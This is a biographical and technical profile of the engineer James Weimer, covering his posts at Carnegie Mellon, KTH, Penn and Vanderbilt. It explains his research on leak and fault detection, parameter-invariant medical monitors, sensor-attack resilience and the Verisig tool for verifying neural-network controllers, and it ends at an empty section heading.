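# James Weimer: career and research, from Carnegie Mellon to Penn's PRECISE Center and Vanderbilt

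## Education, posts and present role

James (Jim) Weimer is an engineer and an assistant professor of computer science at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee. He works on the safety of computer systems that sense and act on the physical world, especially medical devices and autonomous vehicles. He studied electrical engineering at Purdue University and Carnegie Mellon University and then worked at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. After that he spent at least nine years at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) and moved to Vanderbilt in 2022. He also co-founded two medical device companies, Neuralert and Vasowatch.

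### The vocabulary of the field

A *cyber-physical system* uses software to sense and act on the physical world. Examples range in size from power grids and cars to automated insulin pumps, in which a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program calculates the insulin dose, and the pump delivers it.

The program that chooses the insulin dose is the *controller*. Control engineers call the physical system it acts on the *plant*, which here is the patient's body. Together they form a *closed loop*, because the dose lowers the patient's glucose and the lower reading changes the next dose. Insulin keeps working for hours, so doses that each look reasonable can add up to a harmful one. An engineer who examines only the controller can miss this danger.

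Engineers call a system *learning-enabled* if at least one of its components learned its behaviour from data. A pump would qualify if its dosing rule was learned from thousands of patient records instead of written by a person as a formula. The medical use of the term is a little wider. Vanderbilt University's news page *James Weimer* applies it to smart medical systems that give caregivers feedback they can act on, so it includes a device that only advises a nurse, who then acts on the advice.

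A *monitor* tracks a running system or a patient and raises an alarm, but it does not choose doses. It can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is an alarm with no real event behind it. For example, a patient rolls onto the sensor in bed, the reading drops, and the device wakes the household. A *miss* is a real event, such as a dangerous fall in glucose, that triggers no alarm. Making the monitor more sensitive to small changes reduces misses but increases false alarms, and making it less sensitive does the reverse.

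In their tutorial slides, *Parameter-Invariant Monitor Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Weimer, Sokolsky and Lee treat event detection as a choice between two hypotheses, "nothing has happened" and "the event has happened". The designer first limits the rate of false alarms, then tries to catch as many real events as possible within that limit. The limit matters because many people would switch off a device that gave false alarms every day. A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so a monitor that tests each reading and wrongly reacts to one in a hundred would give the patient about three false alarms a day.

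Data are the hard part. Severe events are rare, so there are few recordings of them, and patients differ from one another. In *Parameter-Invariant Monitor Design for Cyber Physical Systems*, Weimer, Ivanov and colleagues (2018) describe the problem more generally. They write that the data are often sparse and may include few examples of the critical events, and that the systems and their surroundings vary a great deal. Weimer calls this "thin data".

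### Purdue and Carnegie Mellon, to 2010

Weimer earned a B.S. in electrical engineering from Purdue in 2005, then an M.S. in 2007 and a Ph.D. in 2010 from Carnegie Mellon, both in electrical and computer engineering, according to his Vanderbilt University faculty page, *James Weimer*. He submitted his dissertation, *Large-Scale Multiple-Source Detection Using Wireless Sensor Networks*, in May 2010.

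His advisors were Bruce Krogh and Bruno Sinopoli, and José Moura, Raj Rajkumar and Mitch Small sat on the committee. The dissertation concerns how to use many cheap wireless sensors to decide which of many possible sources have become active. The US Department of Energy's National Energy Technology Laboratory funded the work, which helps explain the case study, a site that stores carbon dioxide underground and might leak. Weimer built a test bed of 22 wireless sensors to stand in for such a site.

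He was already using "cyber-physical" there to describe problems such as making a sensor network's batteries last without losing accuracy, sharing limited bandwidth, and coping with lost messages and dead sensors. The term was fairly new. The *About Us* page of ICONS, the Vanderbilt research institute Weimer now belongs to, dates the rise of cyber-physical systems as a research area to the late 2000s, when he was a graduate student.

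### Stockholm, between 2010 and 2013

Between Carnegie Mellon and Penn, Weimer was at KTH in Stockholm, a stop that Vanderbilt's short biographies omit. *Large-Scale Source Localization with a Wireless Sensor Network Application*, which he wrote with Sinopoli and Krogh, lists his address as KTH and those of his two former advisors as Carnegie Mellon. They wrote the paper for a congress held in Milan from 28 August to 2 September 2011. It credits a US funder, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, and two Swedish ones, the Swedish Research Council and the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation.

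In Sweden, Weimer soon moved from gas leaks to buildings. In *Active actuator fault detection and diagnostics in HVAC systems*, Weimer, Ahmadi and colleagues (2012) looked for stuck valves and vents in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. For a follow-up, *Parameter-Invariant Actuator Fault Diagnostics in Cyber-Physical Systems with Application to Building Automation*, Weimer, Araujo and colleagues (2013) ran experiments on the second floor of the KTH campus building that houses the School of Electrical Engineering, where they could read the temperature in individual rooms and open or close the vents.

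In this second paper, Weimer and colleagues wrote that an earlier detector from their group had a low false-alarm rate overall, but that the rate varied with conditions such as open windows and the weather. They called this undesirable because building managers stop trusting a system that behaves erratically. They wanted a detector whose performance would stay the same when the building's unknown properties changed, an aim that reappears in Weimer's later medical work.

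Weimer had left KTH by the time this paper came out. It lists him in Penn's computer science department and all five of his co-authors at KTH, and he and colleagues presented it at a workshop at Johns Hopkins University in March 2013. So he arrived in Stockholm between May 2010 and the summer of 2011 and was at Penn by March 2013. The exact months are unknown, and so is his job title at KTH, although a postdoctoral position would be usual at that stage.

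His host is uncertain too. The two senior people on the building papers are Karl Henrik Johansson and Henrik Sandberg, both of the ACCESS Linnaeus Centre, a research centre in KTH's School of Electrical Engineering. The list of former postdocs on Sandberg's home page, KTH's *Henrik Sandberg*, includes Iman Shames, who worked on the 2012 paper, but not Weimer. This suggests that Johansson, the last-named author on both building papers, is the likelier host, though such lists can be incomplete and visitors often have no single host.

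### Penn and the PRECISE Center, by 2013 to 2022

Weimer's long stay at Penn is oddly hard to date in detail. The 2013 paper fixes the latest possible arrival but gives no title. His title at the end of the stay comes from the announcement of his next job, Vanderbilt University School of Engineering's *New School of Engineering faculty members strengthen critical research areas*, which has him joining from Penn as a research assistant professor. When he became one is not known. (The announcement also puts him in a "Department of Engineering and Applied Sciences", which looks like a slip for Penn's engineering school. The 2013 paper has the Department of Computer and Information Sciences.)

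At an American university, a tenure-track assistant professor usually has about six years to earn a permanent post, teaches regularly, and is paid by the university for the academic year. A research assistant professor normally has no route to tenure, holds a renewable fixed-term appointment, and teaches little or not at all. Most or all of the salary has to come from research grants, so a research assistant professor needs steady outside funding and usually finds it in a large group.

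Weimer's group was the PRECISE Center (Penn Research in Embedded Computing and Integrated Systems Engineering), where computer scientists work with electrical and systems engineers to study computer-controlled machines that interact with the world. Penn Engineering's *The PRECISE Center Turns 15* put the Center's average size at more than 40 doctoral students and 12 postdoctoral fellows a year. By then, it had received more than $60 million in outside grants from the US Departments of Defense, Transportation and Energy, the National Science Foundation and industry. Penn Engineering counted F1TENTH, a platform for racing small autonomous cars, among the Center's best-known products, along with Verisig, a tool for verifying neural networks used as controllers, which Weimer helped develop. It also thanked him by name in the article as a former member of the Center's faculty.

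Insup Lee co-founded PRECISE in 2008 and directs it. He is a professor of computer and information science, with a secondary appointment in the department of biostatistics, epidemiology and informatics at Penn's medical school. According to Penn Engineering's *Insup Lee*, his research centres on the correctness, safety and security of systems on which lives depend, such as medical devices and autonomous vehicles, and includes methods for checking that a system behaves correctly while it runs. Weimer's current research also focuses on medical devices and autonomous vehicles. His dissertation and the Stockholm papers dealt with gas leaks and ventilation, so he seems to have turned to medicine at Penn. Lee, who co-authored much of his work from that time, is the obvious influence.

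Weimer also held a faculty post at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The only source for this is *James Weimer*, the profile on his Vanderbilt University institute's website. It doesn't give his job title or dates, so it is unclear whether he held the post alongside the one at Penn or separately.

### Vanderbilt since 2022

Vanderbilt's School of Engineering appointed nine new professors for the 2022–2023 academic year. Weimer was one of six computer scientists it recruited through Destination Vanderbilt, a $100 million programme for hiring faculty in key disciplines. By then, he had won three best paper awards, according to the school.

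The new title dropped the word "research", and the position itself probably changed too. In February 2024, Vanderbilt University announced that Weimer had won a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation, which reserves these grants for untenured faculty in tenure-track or equivalent positions.

As of August 2026 he was still an assistant professor of computer science, which is ordinary four years into a tenure-track post, and had a secondary appointment in biomedical engineering. Vanderbilt's technology transfer office (CTTC) listed the same rank in July in *James Weimer, Ph.D*. No later promotion is known.

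He directs the Internet of Medical Things Lab, named for networked medical devices, and runs Vanderbilt's Medical Device Club. He belongs to the Vanderbilt Institute for Surgery and Engineering. As one of the university's Innovation Ambassadors, he advises colleagues who want to bring an invention to market. He also helps manage the review of submitted papers as an associate editor of two Association for Computing Machinery journals, *ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems* and *ACM Transactions on Computing for Healthcare*.

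On his Vanderbilt University home page, Weimer says his research aims to provide safety guarantees and predictable performance for learning-enabled cyber-physical systems. The obstacles he lists are unmodelled variability, anomalies, sensor limitations, and *dataset shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Such a shift would occur if an insulin controller trained on adults were used for children. One of his remedies is to design better experiments so that the data are less sparse.

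The organisations around him have changed their names since he arrived, so older biographies give outdated ones. In 2022 his department was part of the School of Engineering. Vanderbilt then founded a College of Connected Computing, its first new college in 40 years, under the roboticist Matthew Johnson-Roberson. The Department of Computer Science was due to join it in the fall of 2025, according to Vanderbilt University's *College of Connected Computing*. The move evidently happened, since a 2026 Vanderbilt news item lists another assistant professor of computer science in the new college.

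The second change was to the name of Weimer's research institute. Founded in 1998, it was called the Institute for Software Integrated Systems (ISIS) for most of its history. On 15 September 2026, Vanderbilt University announced its new name, the Institute for Convergent Software Integrated Systems (ICONS). The institute says the meaning of "system" has broadened since the late 1990s, when it meant a small computer network and its embedded software. ICONS now applies the word to a highway that human drivers share with AI-driven vehicles, or to a patient whose condition researchers model to help choose a treatment.

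### Main collaborators

Weimer has usually worked in teams. The names below come from his papers and Vanderbilt's announcements. Rankless' *James Weimer*, an automatically compiled citation profile, lists Kin Cheong Sou, Miroslav Pajic, George Pappas, Nicola Bezzo and Paulo Tabuada as additional frequent co-authors.

- **Carnegie Mellon:** Bruce Krogh and Bruno Sinopoli, his advisors, who went on publishing with him after he left.
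- **KTH:** Karl Henrik Johansson, Henrik Sandberg, José Araujo, Seyed Alireza Ahmadi and Iman Shames, and probably Sou, who was one of Sandberg's postdocs.
- **Penn:** Insup Lee, Oleg Sokolsky, Sanjian Chen, Alexander Roederer and Radoslav Ivanov, who was still a student when their 2018 article appeared. Pajic, Pappas and Bezzo also belong to this period, as does Tabuada, who worked with the group from the University of California, Los Angeles.
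- **Vanderbilt:** Kevin Leach, a fellow computer scientist and his partner on a 2024 federal award for the security of medical device software.

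## Detecting leaks, attacks and illness from incomplete data

Power plants can capture carbon dioxide and pump it underground, but someone then has to check for years that it stays there. A storage site may cover hundreds of square kilometres and leak in several places at once. In his dissertation, Weimer studied how to detect these leaks with wireless sensors. Wind disperses the gas before it reaches the sensors, and plants and soil also give off carbon dioxide, so the readings don't directly show where the site is leaking.

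With 100 possible sources, each either leaking or not, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. The textbook approach calculates how well each combination explains the readings and picks the best one. In their paper for the Milan congress, Weimer and colleagues estimated that a 3.6 GHz computer would need about 4 × 10¹⁸ years to do this. These figures assume that all the leaks start at the same moment. If each leak can start at any of T times, the number of combinations rises to (T + 1)¹⁰⁰.

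### When to stop taking readings

Weimer built on the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each reading, the test stops if the evidence is strong enough and otherwise continues, whereas a conventional test fixes the number of readings in advance.

The test measures the evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the readings if there is a leak divided by their probability if there is none. If α is the tolerated rate of false alarms and β is the tolerated rate of misses, the test indicates a leak when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and no leak when it falls to β/(1 − α). If both rates are 1%, the thresholds are 99 and 1/99.

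Suppose the noise follows a bell curve and a leak raises the average reading by one standard deviation. It is easier to work with logarithms, because each reading then simply adds to a running total. A reading of x standard deviations above background adds x − 0.5, and the test stops at +4.6 or −4.6. Readings of 1.4, 0.2 and 2.0 add 0.9, −0.3 and 1.5, which makes 2.1, so the test continues. When there is a leak, the total climbs by 0.5 per reading on average and reaches the threshold after about 9 readings. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs 22. (The 9 is slightly optimistic, since Wald's formula ignores how far the last reading overshoots the threshold, and an unlucky run can take much longer.)

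### Is anything leaking, and which sources?

Wald's test chooses between two hypotheses, not 2¹⁰⁰. Weimer got around this with a two-step procedure, the iterative partial sequential probability ratio test.

The first step tests only whether anything is leaking. The program calculates a likelihood ratio for each of 100 hypotheses, each being that one particular source is the only one leaking, and compares the largest ratio with Wald's thresholds. It raises an alarm if any ratio is high enough, but gives an all-clear only if all 100 are low enough. In one simulated run, the alarm came one time step after a leak began, while an all-clear took more than 20 steps.

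Weimer proved that the shortcut of leaving out the combinations does not worsen the results when there is a single reading and leaks can only raise it. For a series of readings, he had no proof, but the shortcut worked well in simulations.

Step two looks for the leaking sources. The program starts by assuming there are no leaks. It then tries switching each source on or off, keeps the one change that raises the likelihood most, and repeats until no change helps. Each round takes 100 calculations. Step two took 50 seconds on the computer that would have needed 4 × 10¹⁸ years for the full search.

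Weimer showed with a made-up example that the search can stop at a wrong answer. There are four sources, and sources 1 and 3 are leaking. The search switches on source 3 (likelihood ratio 10), then source 1 (12), then source 2 (14), then switches source 3 off (15) and stops, leaving sources 1 and 2 as its answer.

To guard against this, the program also lists sources that it cannot rule out. In the example, the tolerated chance of missing a leaking source is 30%, so the cut-off is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5. Adding source 3 back gives a ratio of 14, which puts it on the list. Adding source 4 gives a ratio of only 4, so it stays off. A crew then inspects sources 1, 2 and 3 and finds that source 2 is not leaking. If the crew's findings change the results enough, the program repeats the search using those findings.

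Reading every sensor at every step would drain the batteries, so Weimer added a rule for choosing which ones to read. The operator sets a target time for the all-clear. If the log ratio is 1, the all-clear threshold is −2 and three steps remain, the ratio has to fall by 1 per step. The program picks the fewest sensors that should achieve this. It reads all of them if the target seems unreachable, and none if the chosen sensors would reach the threshold a step early. A real leak raises the ratio, which widens the gap to the all-clear threshold, so the program reads more sensors when their readings are most valuable.

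An earlier, cruder scheme by Weimer, Sinopoli and Krogh, described in *Multiple Source Detection and Localization in Advection-Diffusion Processes Using Wireless Sensor Networks*, read 100 of 961 simulated sensors at a time, in rotation, and used a denser set only around suspected leaks. It located all three leaks in their first simulation.

### Wind and dead sensors

Weimer compared the iterative test with two simpler ones in a simulation with 100 sensors and 100 possible sources. The simplest raised an alarm when any sensor's reading passed a fixed level. The other estimated the strength of every source and tested whether those estimates fit the readings better than assuming there was no leak. To keep both false alarms and misses at 2%, the iterative test needed an average of 13.5 time steps, the estimation test needed 35, and the fixed-level test needed far more.

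The iterative test loses its advantage when the requirements are loose. With 10% false alarms allowed, it was quickest only if the operator would accept missing less than 1.8% of leaks, and the fixed level was quickest if the operator would accept missing more than 9.4%. Wald's thresholds are conservative, so the test gathers more evidence than loose requirements call for.

In *An approach to leak detection using wireless sensor networks*, Weimer, Krogh and colleagues (2012) tested a gas-leak detector in a simulation that differed from the detector's model, a harder test than one that matched it. The simulated gas spread in three dimensions and the leaks grew over an hour, while the model assumed two dimensions and constant leaks. At 5% false alarms and 10% misses, the detector took 10 steps to detect a leak, compared with 35 for a test that averaged each sensor's recent readings. They called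 this a proof of concept and left field testing for later.

Wind slowed every method. In another simulation, with 22 sensors and 49 possible sources, Weimer allowed at most 1% false alarms and 5% misses. At a wind speed of 8 km/h, the iterative test took an average of 2.2 hours to detect a leak and half an hour to rule one out. The estimation test took 5.5 hours for each, and the fixed level could not meet the limits within 10 hours. Of the sources that the iterative procedure flagged, 91% were leaking, compared with 59% for an estimation-based search, whereas both had exceeded 95% in still air.

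The test bed used light in place of gas. A projector cast simulated gas concentrations onto its 22 sensors as light, and the sensors sent their readings over a real wireless network that sometimes lost them. The table gives results for two distant leaks that start at the same time in a wind of 8.5 km/h, with a reading every ten minutes.

| Condition | Readings before an alarm | Readings before an all-clear | Flagged sources that were leaking |
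|---|---|---|---|
| Lost messages only | 24.8 | 7.7 | 88.7% |
| Sensors about 40 m from their recorded positions | 25.1 | 7.7 | 80.3% |
| Wind different from the model's | 28.8 | 7.7 | 71.4% |
| Some inner sensors dead | 31.1 | 7.7 | 68.5% |
| Some outer sensors dead | 25.6 | 11.7 | 88.2% |

The dead inner sensors were the closest ones downwind of the leaks, which is why losing them made detection so much worse. With those sensors dead, results were worst for two neighbouring leaks that started at different times. Only 48.6% of the sources flagged in that case were leaking.

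The wrong wind speed is the more interesting failure because the error is in the model rather than the equipment. An operator can measure the wind, but the unknown quantities in Weimer's next two applications, buildings and patients, are much harder to measure.

### Testing what the unknowns cannot change

In the KTH building, heat flow depended on the walls and on which doors and windows were open. A test can estimate such unknowns from the data and treat the estimates as correct. With little data, the estimates are often poor, which makes the test's error rates unpredictable.

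Weimer's alternative, *parameter-invariant monitoring*, doesn't estimate the unknown parameters but tests a quantity that they cannot change. For example, one patient's readings might be 5, 5, 5, 8 and another's 50, 50, 50, 53, with neither baseline known in advance. Subtracting each patient's mean (5.75 and 50.75) turns both sets into −0.75, −0.75, −0.75, 2.25. This removes the baseline but keeps the jump, so one threshold can serve both patients.

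The general version replaces the mean with any set of known patterns. In their 2018 article, Weimer and colleagues write the readings as a vector y and put the patterns that the unknowns can produce into the columns of a matrix F. If those columns are perpendicular and of length one, the part of y that no value of the unknowns can explain is

r = (I − FFᵀ)y

where I is the identity matrix. In the example F has a single column, with ½ in all four places, and the formula subtracts the mean. Dividing r by its own length also removes an unknown noise level.

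The monitor then measures how closely the remainder matches the patterns of an event and of normal operation. It raises an alarm if the event match is high and the normal match is low, and raises no alarm if the reverse is true. If both are high, neither model describes the system, and if both are low, the data are too weak to tell. In those two cases, the monitor issues a warning instead of deciding whether an event occurred.

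In the building, heat leaving one room through an open door enters the next, so the total across the rooms, weighted by the air in each, doesn't depend on the door. To imitate a stuck vent in one room, the KTH group held the vent still for three hours while the control signal switched between open and closed every 15 minutes. They aimed for a 10% miss rate. The parameter-invariant monitor missed 10.1% with the window open and 9.8% with it closed. A detector built for an open window missed 10.0% with the window open and 18.2% with it closed. With the window open, this detector had fewer false alarms than the parameter-invariant monitor, 4.0% against 5.1%, so accurate knowledge of the building has some value.

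### Sensors under attack

At Penn, Weimer also worked on systems in which an attacker controls some of the sensors. With Pajic, Bezzo, Pappas, Sokolsky and Lee, he wrote *Design and Implementation of Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, which the University of Pennsylvania dates to April 2017. Their examples of the threat include the Stuxnet attack on industrial controllers and the downing of a US RQ-170 drone.

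Subtracting the mean works here as well. Suppose three sensors on a vehicle give its speed as 20, 20 and 35. Subtracting their mean of 25 leaves −5, −5 and 10. Without noise, any nonzero remainder proves that something is wrong. Weimer and colleagues report that in this case the monitor catches every attack with no false alarms, provided the untouched sensors are always enough to reconstruct the vehicle's state. They add that several other methods can do the same.

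Real sensors are noisy, so small falsifications can be hard to distinguish from noise. As of 2018 the group had no bound on how well the monitor would perform in that case. Redundancy also fails, in general, once the attacker controls more than half of the measurements. Searching for the set of uncompromised sensors raises the same problem as detecting leaks, because the number of combinations grows very quickly.

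An attacker can tamper with training data too. In another 2017 paper, Park, Weimer and Lee studied linear classifiers, which sort cases by a weighted sum of their features. They proved that adding a majority constraint makes such a classifier strictly more resilient to worst-case tampering, and tested the method on heart-rhythm data.

### Meals and low oxygen

People with type 1 diabetes need extra insulin when they eat, but their own reports of meals are unreliable. A monitor could infer meals from glucose readings, but the same meal affects people differently. The parameter-invariant detector treats each reading as a weighted sum of the previous five readings and five insulin doses, plus a constant. The ten weights and the constant vary from patient to patient. The detector removes everything in the readings that some choice of these values could explain and looks for a meal in what remains,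 so it never has to estimate them.

On clinical recordings, the new detector caught 86.9% of meals with 2.01 false alarms a day. Three published meal detectors, tuned to nearly the same false-alarm rate, caught between 73.4% and 79.4%. The variation between patients matters more for the method's central claim. The new detector caught at least 55% of each patient's meals, and no patient had more than 3.7 false alarms a day. The other three had lower minimum detection rates and higher maximum false-alarm rates.

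The second clinical study involved infants having part of a lung removed. A small shift of the breathing tube can leave an infant breathing with one lung, a condition called a pulmonary shunt. Blood oxygen then falls dangerously, but the usual fingertip sensor shows the fall late. The monitor predicted 88% of critical shunts, about 90 seconds before the fingertip reading dropped, with one false alarm an hour. A standard change detector that relied on estimated parameters detected 18% at the same false-alarm rate.

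The meal result is more convincing because the competing methods were purpose-built. The 18% mostly shows how poorly parameter estimates can perform with noisy, incomplete data. The 2018 article does not give the number of patients in either study, so it is hard to judge how much the percentages would change in a new group. The researchers also appear to have tuned the false-alarm rates on the same recordings they report. Even so, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia was using an implementation of the shunt monitor, according to a 2018 abstract in the University of Pennsylvania's repository.

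### What the method gives up

Subtraction removes information along with the nuisance. If a patient's readings go from 5, 5, 5, 5 to 8, 8, 8, 8 between two recordings, subtraction leaves four zeros both times. The monitor therefore cannot detect an event that looks just like a change in an unknown parameter. Dividing by the length of the remainder also removes information, because a jump of 3 and a jump of 6 then look the same.

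Each unknown also increases the amount of data needed. The meal detector removes 11 unknowns, and because 11 unknowns can fit almost any 11 readings perfectly, it can detect a meal only in a longer record. A more detailed model of the body would have more unknowns, so the detector would have to wait longer.

The method can handle unknown values, but the designer still has to supply the right patterns. If these are badly wrong, the unexplained part of the signal is much larger than either match, and the monitor misses events. The mathematical guarantee of a constant false-alarm rate requires well-behaved noise, such as independent errors that follow a bell curve, and Weimer and colleagues claim only "near-constant" rates in practice. The meal detector builds F from past glucose readings, so an attacker who falsifies those readings changes the model as well as the data.

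The group later widened the range of events a monitor can check. *Parameter Invariant Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to a formal language for timing requirements, such as "the reading must return to normal within ten minutes".

When they had labelled recordings, Weimer and his colleagues also used ordinary machine learning. In a 2018 study in the University of Pennsylvania's repository, Nguyen, Jang and colleagues trained a classifier that could silence false low-oxygen alarms or decline to decide. On data from 100 children in hospital, it silenced 23.12% of the false alarms and none of the clinically significant ones. A hundred children are too few to rule out that it would, in rare cases, silence a significant alarm, and a hospital would have to weigh that risk against the benefit of fewer false alarms.

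## Verifying neural networks used as controllers

Around 2018, while still building monitors, Weimer and his colleagues at Penn began trying to prove in advance that certain failures could not happen. Their main example was a vehicle steered by a neural network. They wanted to prove that it would never enter an unsafe state, such as being too close to a wall.

A neural network is a large formula with numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training. Engineers usually test a neural network controller by running it many times. But a tiny change in the input can change the output drastically, so a hundred safe runs don't guarantee that the next one will be safe, even if it starts a millimetre from one of them. A proof of safety has to cover every starting point in a range.

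### Why checking the network is not enough

Existing tools could already prove facts about a network on its own, such as that the steering angle never exceeds 15 degrees for any input within given limits. That does not make the car safe, because a 10-degree turn that is right at a corner can be wrong beside a wall. The car's position depends on the network's earlier decisions, and it is usually unclear which fact about the network would make the whole closed loop safe. These tools also worked with functions made of straight-line pieces, whereas the equations of a turning car contain sines and cosines.

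The proof therefore has to follow the network and the vehicle together. If X₀ is the set of possible starting states, the claim to prove is

x(0) ∈ X₀ ⇒ x(t) is safe for all t ≥ 0

where x(t) is the state at time t, such as the car's position, speed and heading. In practice, the group's proofs cover a limited time, such as seven seconds.

The usual method is *reachability analysis*, which computes a set containing every state the system can reach from X₀. If the set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the computed set nearly always includes states the system can't reach.

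### Turning a network into equations

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues showed in *Verisig* (2018) how to apply existing reachability tools to a network and a vehicle together. Each neuron in their networks adds up its weighted inputs and an offset to get a number x, then outputs the sigmoid s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This function is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and has slope s(1 − s).

Verisig treats the neuron as if it reached its answer gradually, over one unit of imaginary time. With g(t) = s(tx), the value starts at g(0) = 0.5, follows the differential equation

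dg/dt = x g (1 − g)

and arrives at g(1) = s(x), the neuron's real output. This looks like a detour, but reachability tools already know how to follow differential equations.

Suppose x can be anything from 1 to 2. At t = 0, g is exactly 0.5. At t = 0.5, it lies between 0.622 and 0.731. At t = 1, it lies between 0.731 and 0.881, so no input in the range can produce an output outside those bounds.

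All the neurons in a layer run at the same time. When t reaches 1, the system resets the clock and repeats the process with the next layer's weights. The last layer produces the control action, such as a steering angle. The vehicle's equations then run for, say, a tenth of a second, and the new position produces new sensor readings for the network. Physical time does not advance in the model while the network computes. Engineers call this mixture of smooth change and sudden switches a hybrid system, and Verisig passes it to Flow*, an existing reachability tool.

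The conversion is exact. Ivanov and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, an algorithm can always settle questions about the outputs of a network with one hidden layer. Their proof covers deeper networks only if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement about exponentials in number theory, is true. Including the vehicle in the analysis makes the problem harder. No algorithm can settle every case for general hybrid systems, so the tools have to approximate.

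### How the error grows

A car might start up to 1 m from the centre of a road, on either side. If its controller halves that distance at each step, the car is within 0.5 m of the centre after one step and within 0.25 m after two.

A crude tool that stores only ranges would record that the position is between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5, but not that the two always have opposite signs. Adding the ranges gives a position between −1.5 and 1.5 after one step, and between −2.25 and 2.25 after two. If there is a wall 2 m from the centre, the proof fails even though the car is safe.

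Flow* avoids much of this error by using *Taylor models*. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error, and the polynomial preserves the link between position and correction. The error intervals still grow, and over a long run they can become too wide for the result to be useful. The group therefore cut the starting range into small pieces and verified each one separately. This reduced the error but multiplied the work, and they had to choose the pieces by hand.

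### The first proofs

Mountain Car is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. A car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum. It earns 100 points at the top and loses points for using its engine. Researchers usually consider the exercise solved if the average score over 100 random starts is at least 90.

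Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove that the car scores at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. Their controller had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Verisig proved this for 12 pieces of the range, covering −0.59 to −0.4, and took between 8 and 24 minutes for each. It failed on the remaining piece. The researchers then started the car at −0.6, and it scored only 88, so the failed proof had exposed a real weakness in the controller. They suspected that training had included too few starts from that end.

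Their other example was a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, following a planned path between obstacles. The network had two hidden layers of 20 neurons and selected one of eight actions. For starts within 5 cm of the plan along each horizontal axis, Verisig proved that the drone stays within 0.32 m of the plan for 30 steps. The starting region was split into 16 pieces, and each took 11 to 59 minutes to verify. The drone was harder to verify than the car because a small uncertainty can change the network's action, and Verisig then has to follow both possibilities.

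These were proofs about simulated machines that knew their own position and speed exactly. A real vehicle has to work from sensors.

### A car that sees with lasers

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) then studied a small racing car from the F1TENTH competition. The car measures distances with LiDAR, which sends out laser beams and times their reflections. A full scan has 1,081 beams, but the network steered the car using only 21 to 61 of them. The car ran at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s.

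The task was to drive down a hallway and turn right. The car could start anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide, and the proof had to show that it stayed at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds. The researchers trained controllers with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and the newer TD3. Each controller had two hidden layers of either 64 or 128 neurons.

Verisig proved that seven of the 12 controllers that used 21 beams were safe. Verification ran out of time on four others, and the software crashed on one. Each successful proof needed 40 to 100 pieces, which took an average of one to 2.4 hours each, although many could run at once on an 80-core machine.

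With 41 beams, Verisig nearly verified the smaller network, but two of the 100 pieces were still unfinished after 24 hours. It failed on the larger network at 41 beams and on both sizes at 61. So Verisig could handle about 40 beams or about 250 neurons, but not both.

The network took only about 10% of the computing time, and the car and its sensors took most of the rest. If the car's position is slightly uncertain, a beam near a corner might hit either of two walls, and the tool has to check both cases. More beams mean more combinations of cases to check.

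### Faster versions and rival tools

The group then made the calculation itself cheaper. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, dropped the imaginary time and approximated each sigmoid directly with a Taylor model. For the neuron with inputs from 1 to 2, a suitable polynomial is

0.818 + 0.149(x − 1.5) − 0.047(x − 1.5)²

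which is within 0.001 of the true output everywhere in the range. On a cruise-control problem, the time per piece fell from over nine hours to about 25 minutes.

*Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021), addressed the growth of the error. A box around a long, diagonal set contains a lot of empty space, so the new version first rotates the axes to fit the set. When the error interval becomes too large, it also replaces the whole set with a slightly bigger one that has no separate error interval. The polynomial can then track the extra size, which slows the error's later growth.

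The table compares the two Taylor-model versions on single pieces of the starting range. Verisig 2.0 ran on 40 processor cores.

| Problem | Hidden layers × neurons | 2020 version | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, small network | 2 × 16 | 33 s | 48 s |
| Mountain Car, large network | 2 × 200 | No proof | 1,241 s |
| Quadrotor | 2 × 20 | 703 s | 636 s |
| Cruise control | 3 × 20 | No proof | 529 s |
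| Racing car, 21 beams | 2 × 64 | 52,021 s | 3,411 s |

Verifying the racing car took 3,654 seconds on a single core, so nearly all of that gain came from the better method rather than the extra processors. Across ten problems, some with more than one network, Verisig 2.0 succeeded in 16 of 17 cases. The exception was a two-variable problem whose network had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, which none of the four tools in the comparison could prove.

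ReachNN*, a competing tool, was faster than Verisig on one problem and 268 times slower on another. NNV, another competing tool, proved none of the cases it could attempt, but its designers had optimised it for networks that use ReLU, a function made of two straight lines. ReLU is probably the most common choice in practice, and Verisig doesn't support it.

Weimer's own contribution is hard to isolate because none of the four papers includes a statement of who did what. Ivanov is the first author on all of them, which in this field usually means that he did most of the work. Weimer is second of five authors on the 2018 paper and third of six on the others. PRECISE (2022) announced on 12 October that Ivanov, Weimer and their four co-authors had won the best paper award of *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems*. The announcement, which comes from Penn rather than the journal, omits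 the paper's title, but its description matches the 2020 article.

The ARCH workshop's yearly "friendly competition" provides an independent comparison of verification tools. Verisig entered the neural-network category in 2019 and 2021. In 2021, Verisig, NNV and JuliaReach attempted seven problems. By May 2022, a different method that combined Taylor models with simple geometric shapes had solved all the 2021 problems, which no earlier tool had done.

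These results are too old to show how Verisig ranks among the tools of 2026. Its general approach has lasted, since the later tool *POLAR-Express* (2023) also uses Taylor models. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) cites both Verisig and Verisig 2.0, but a citation doesn't show that anyone still runs the software.

### From the model to the hallway

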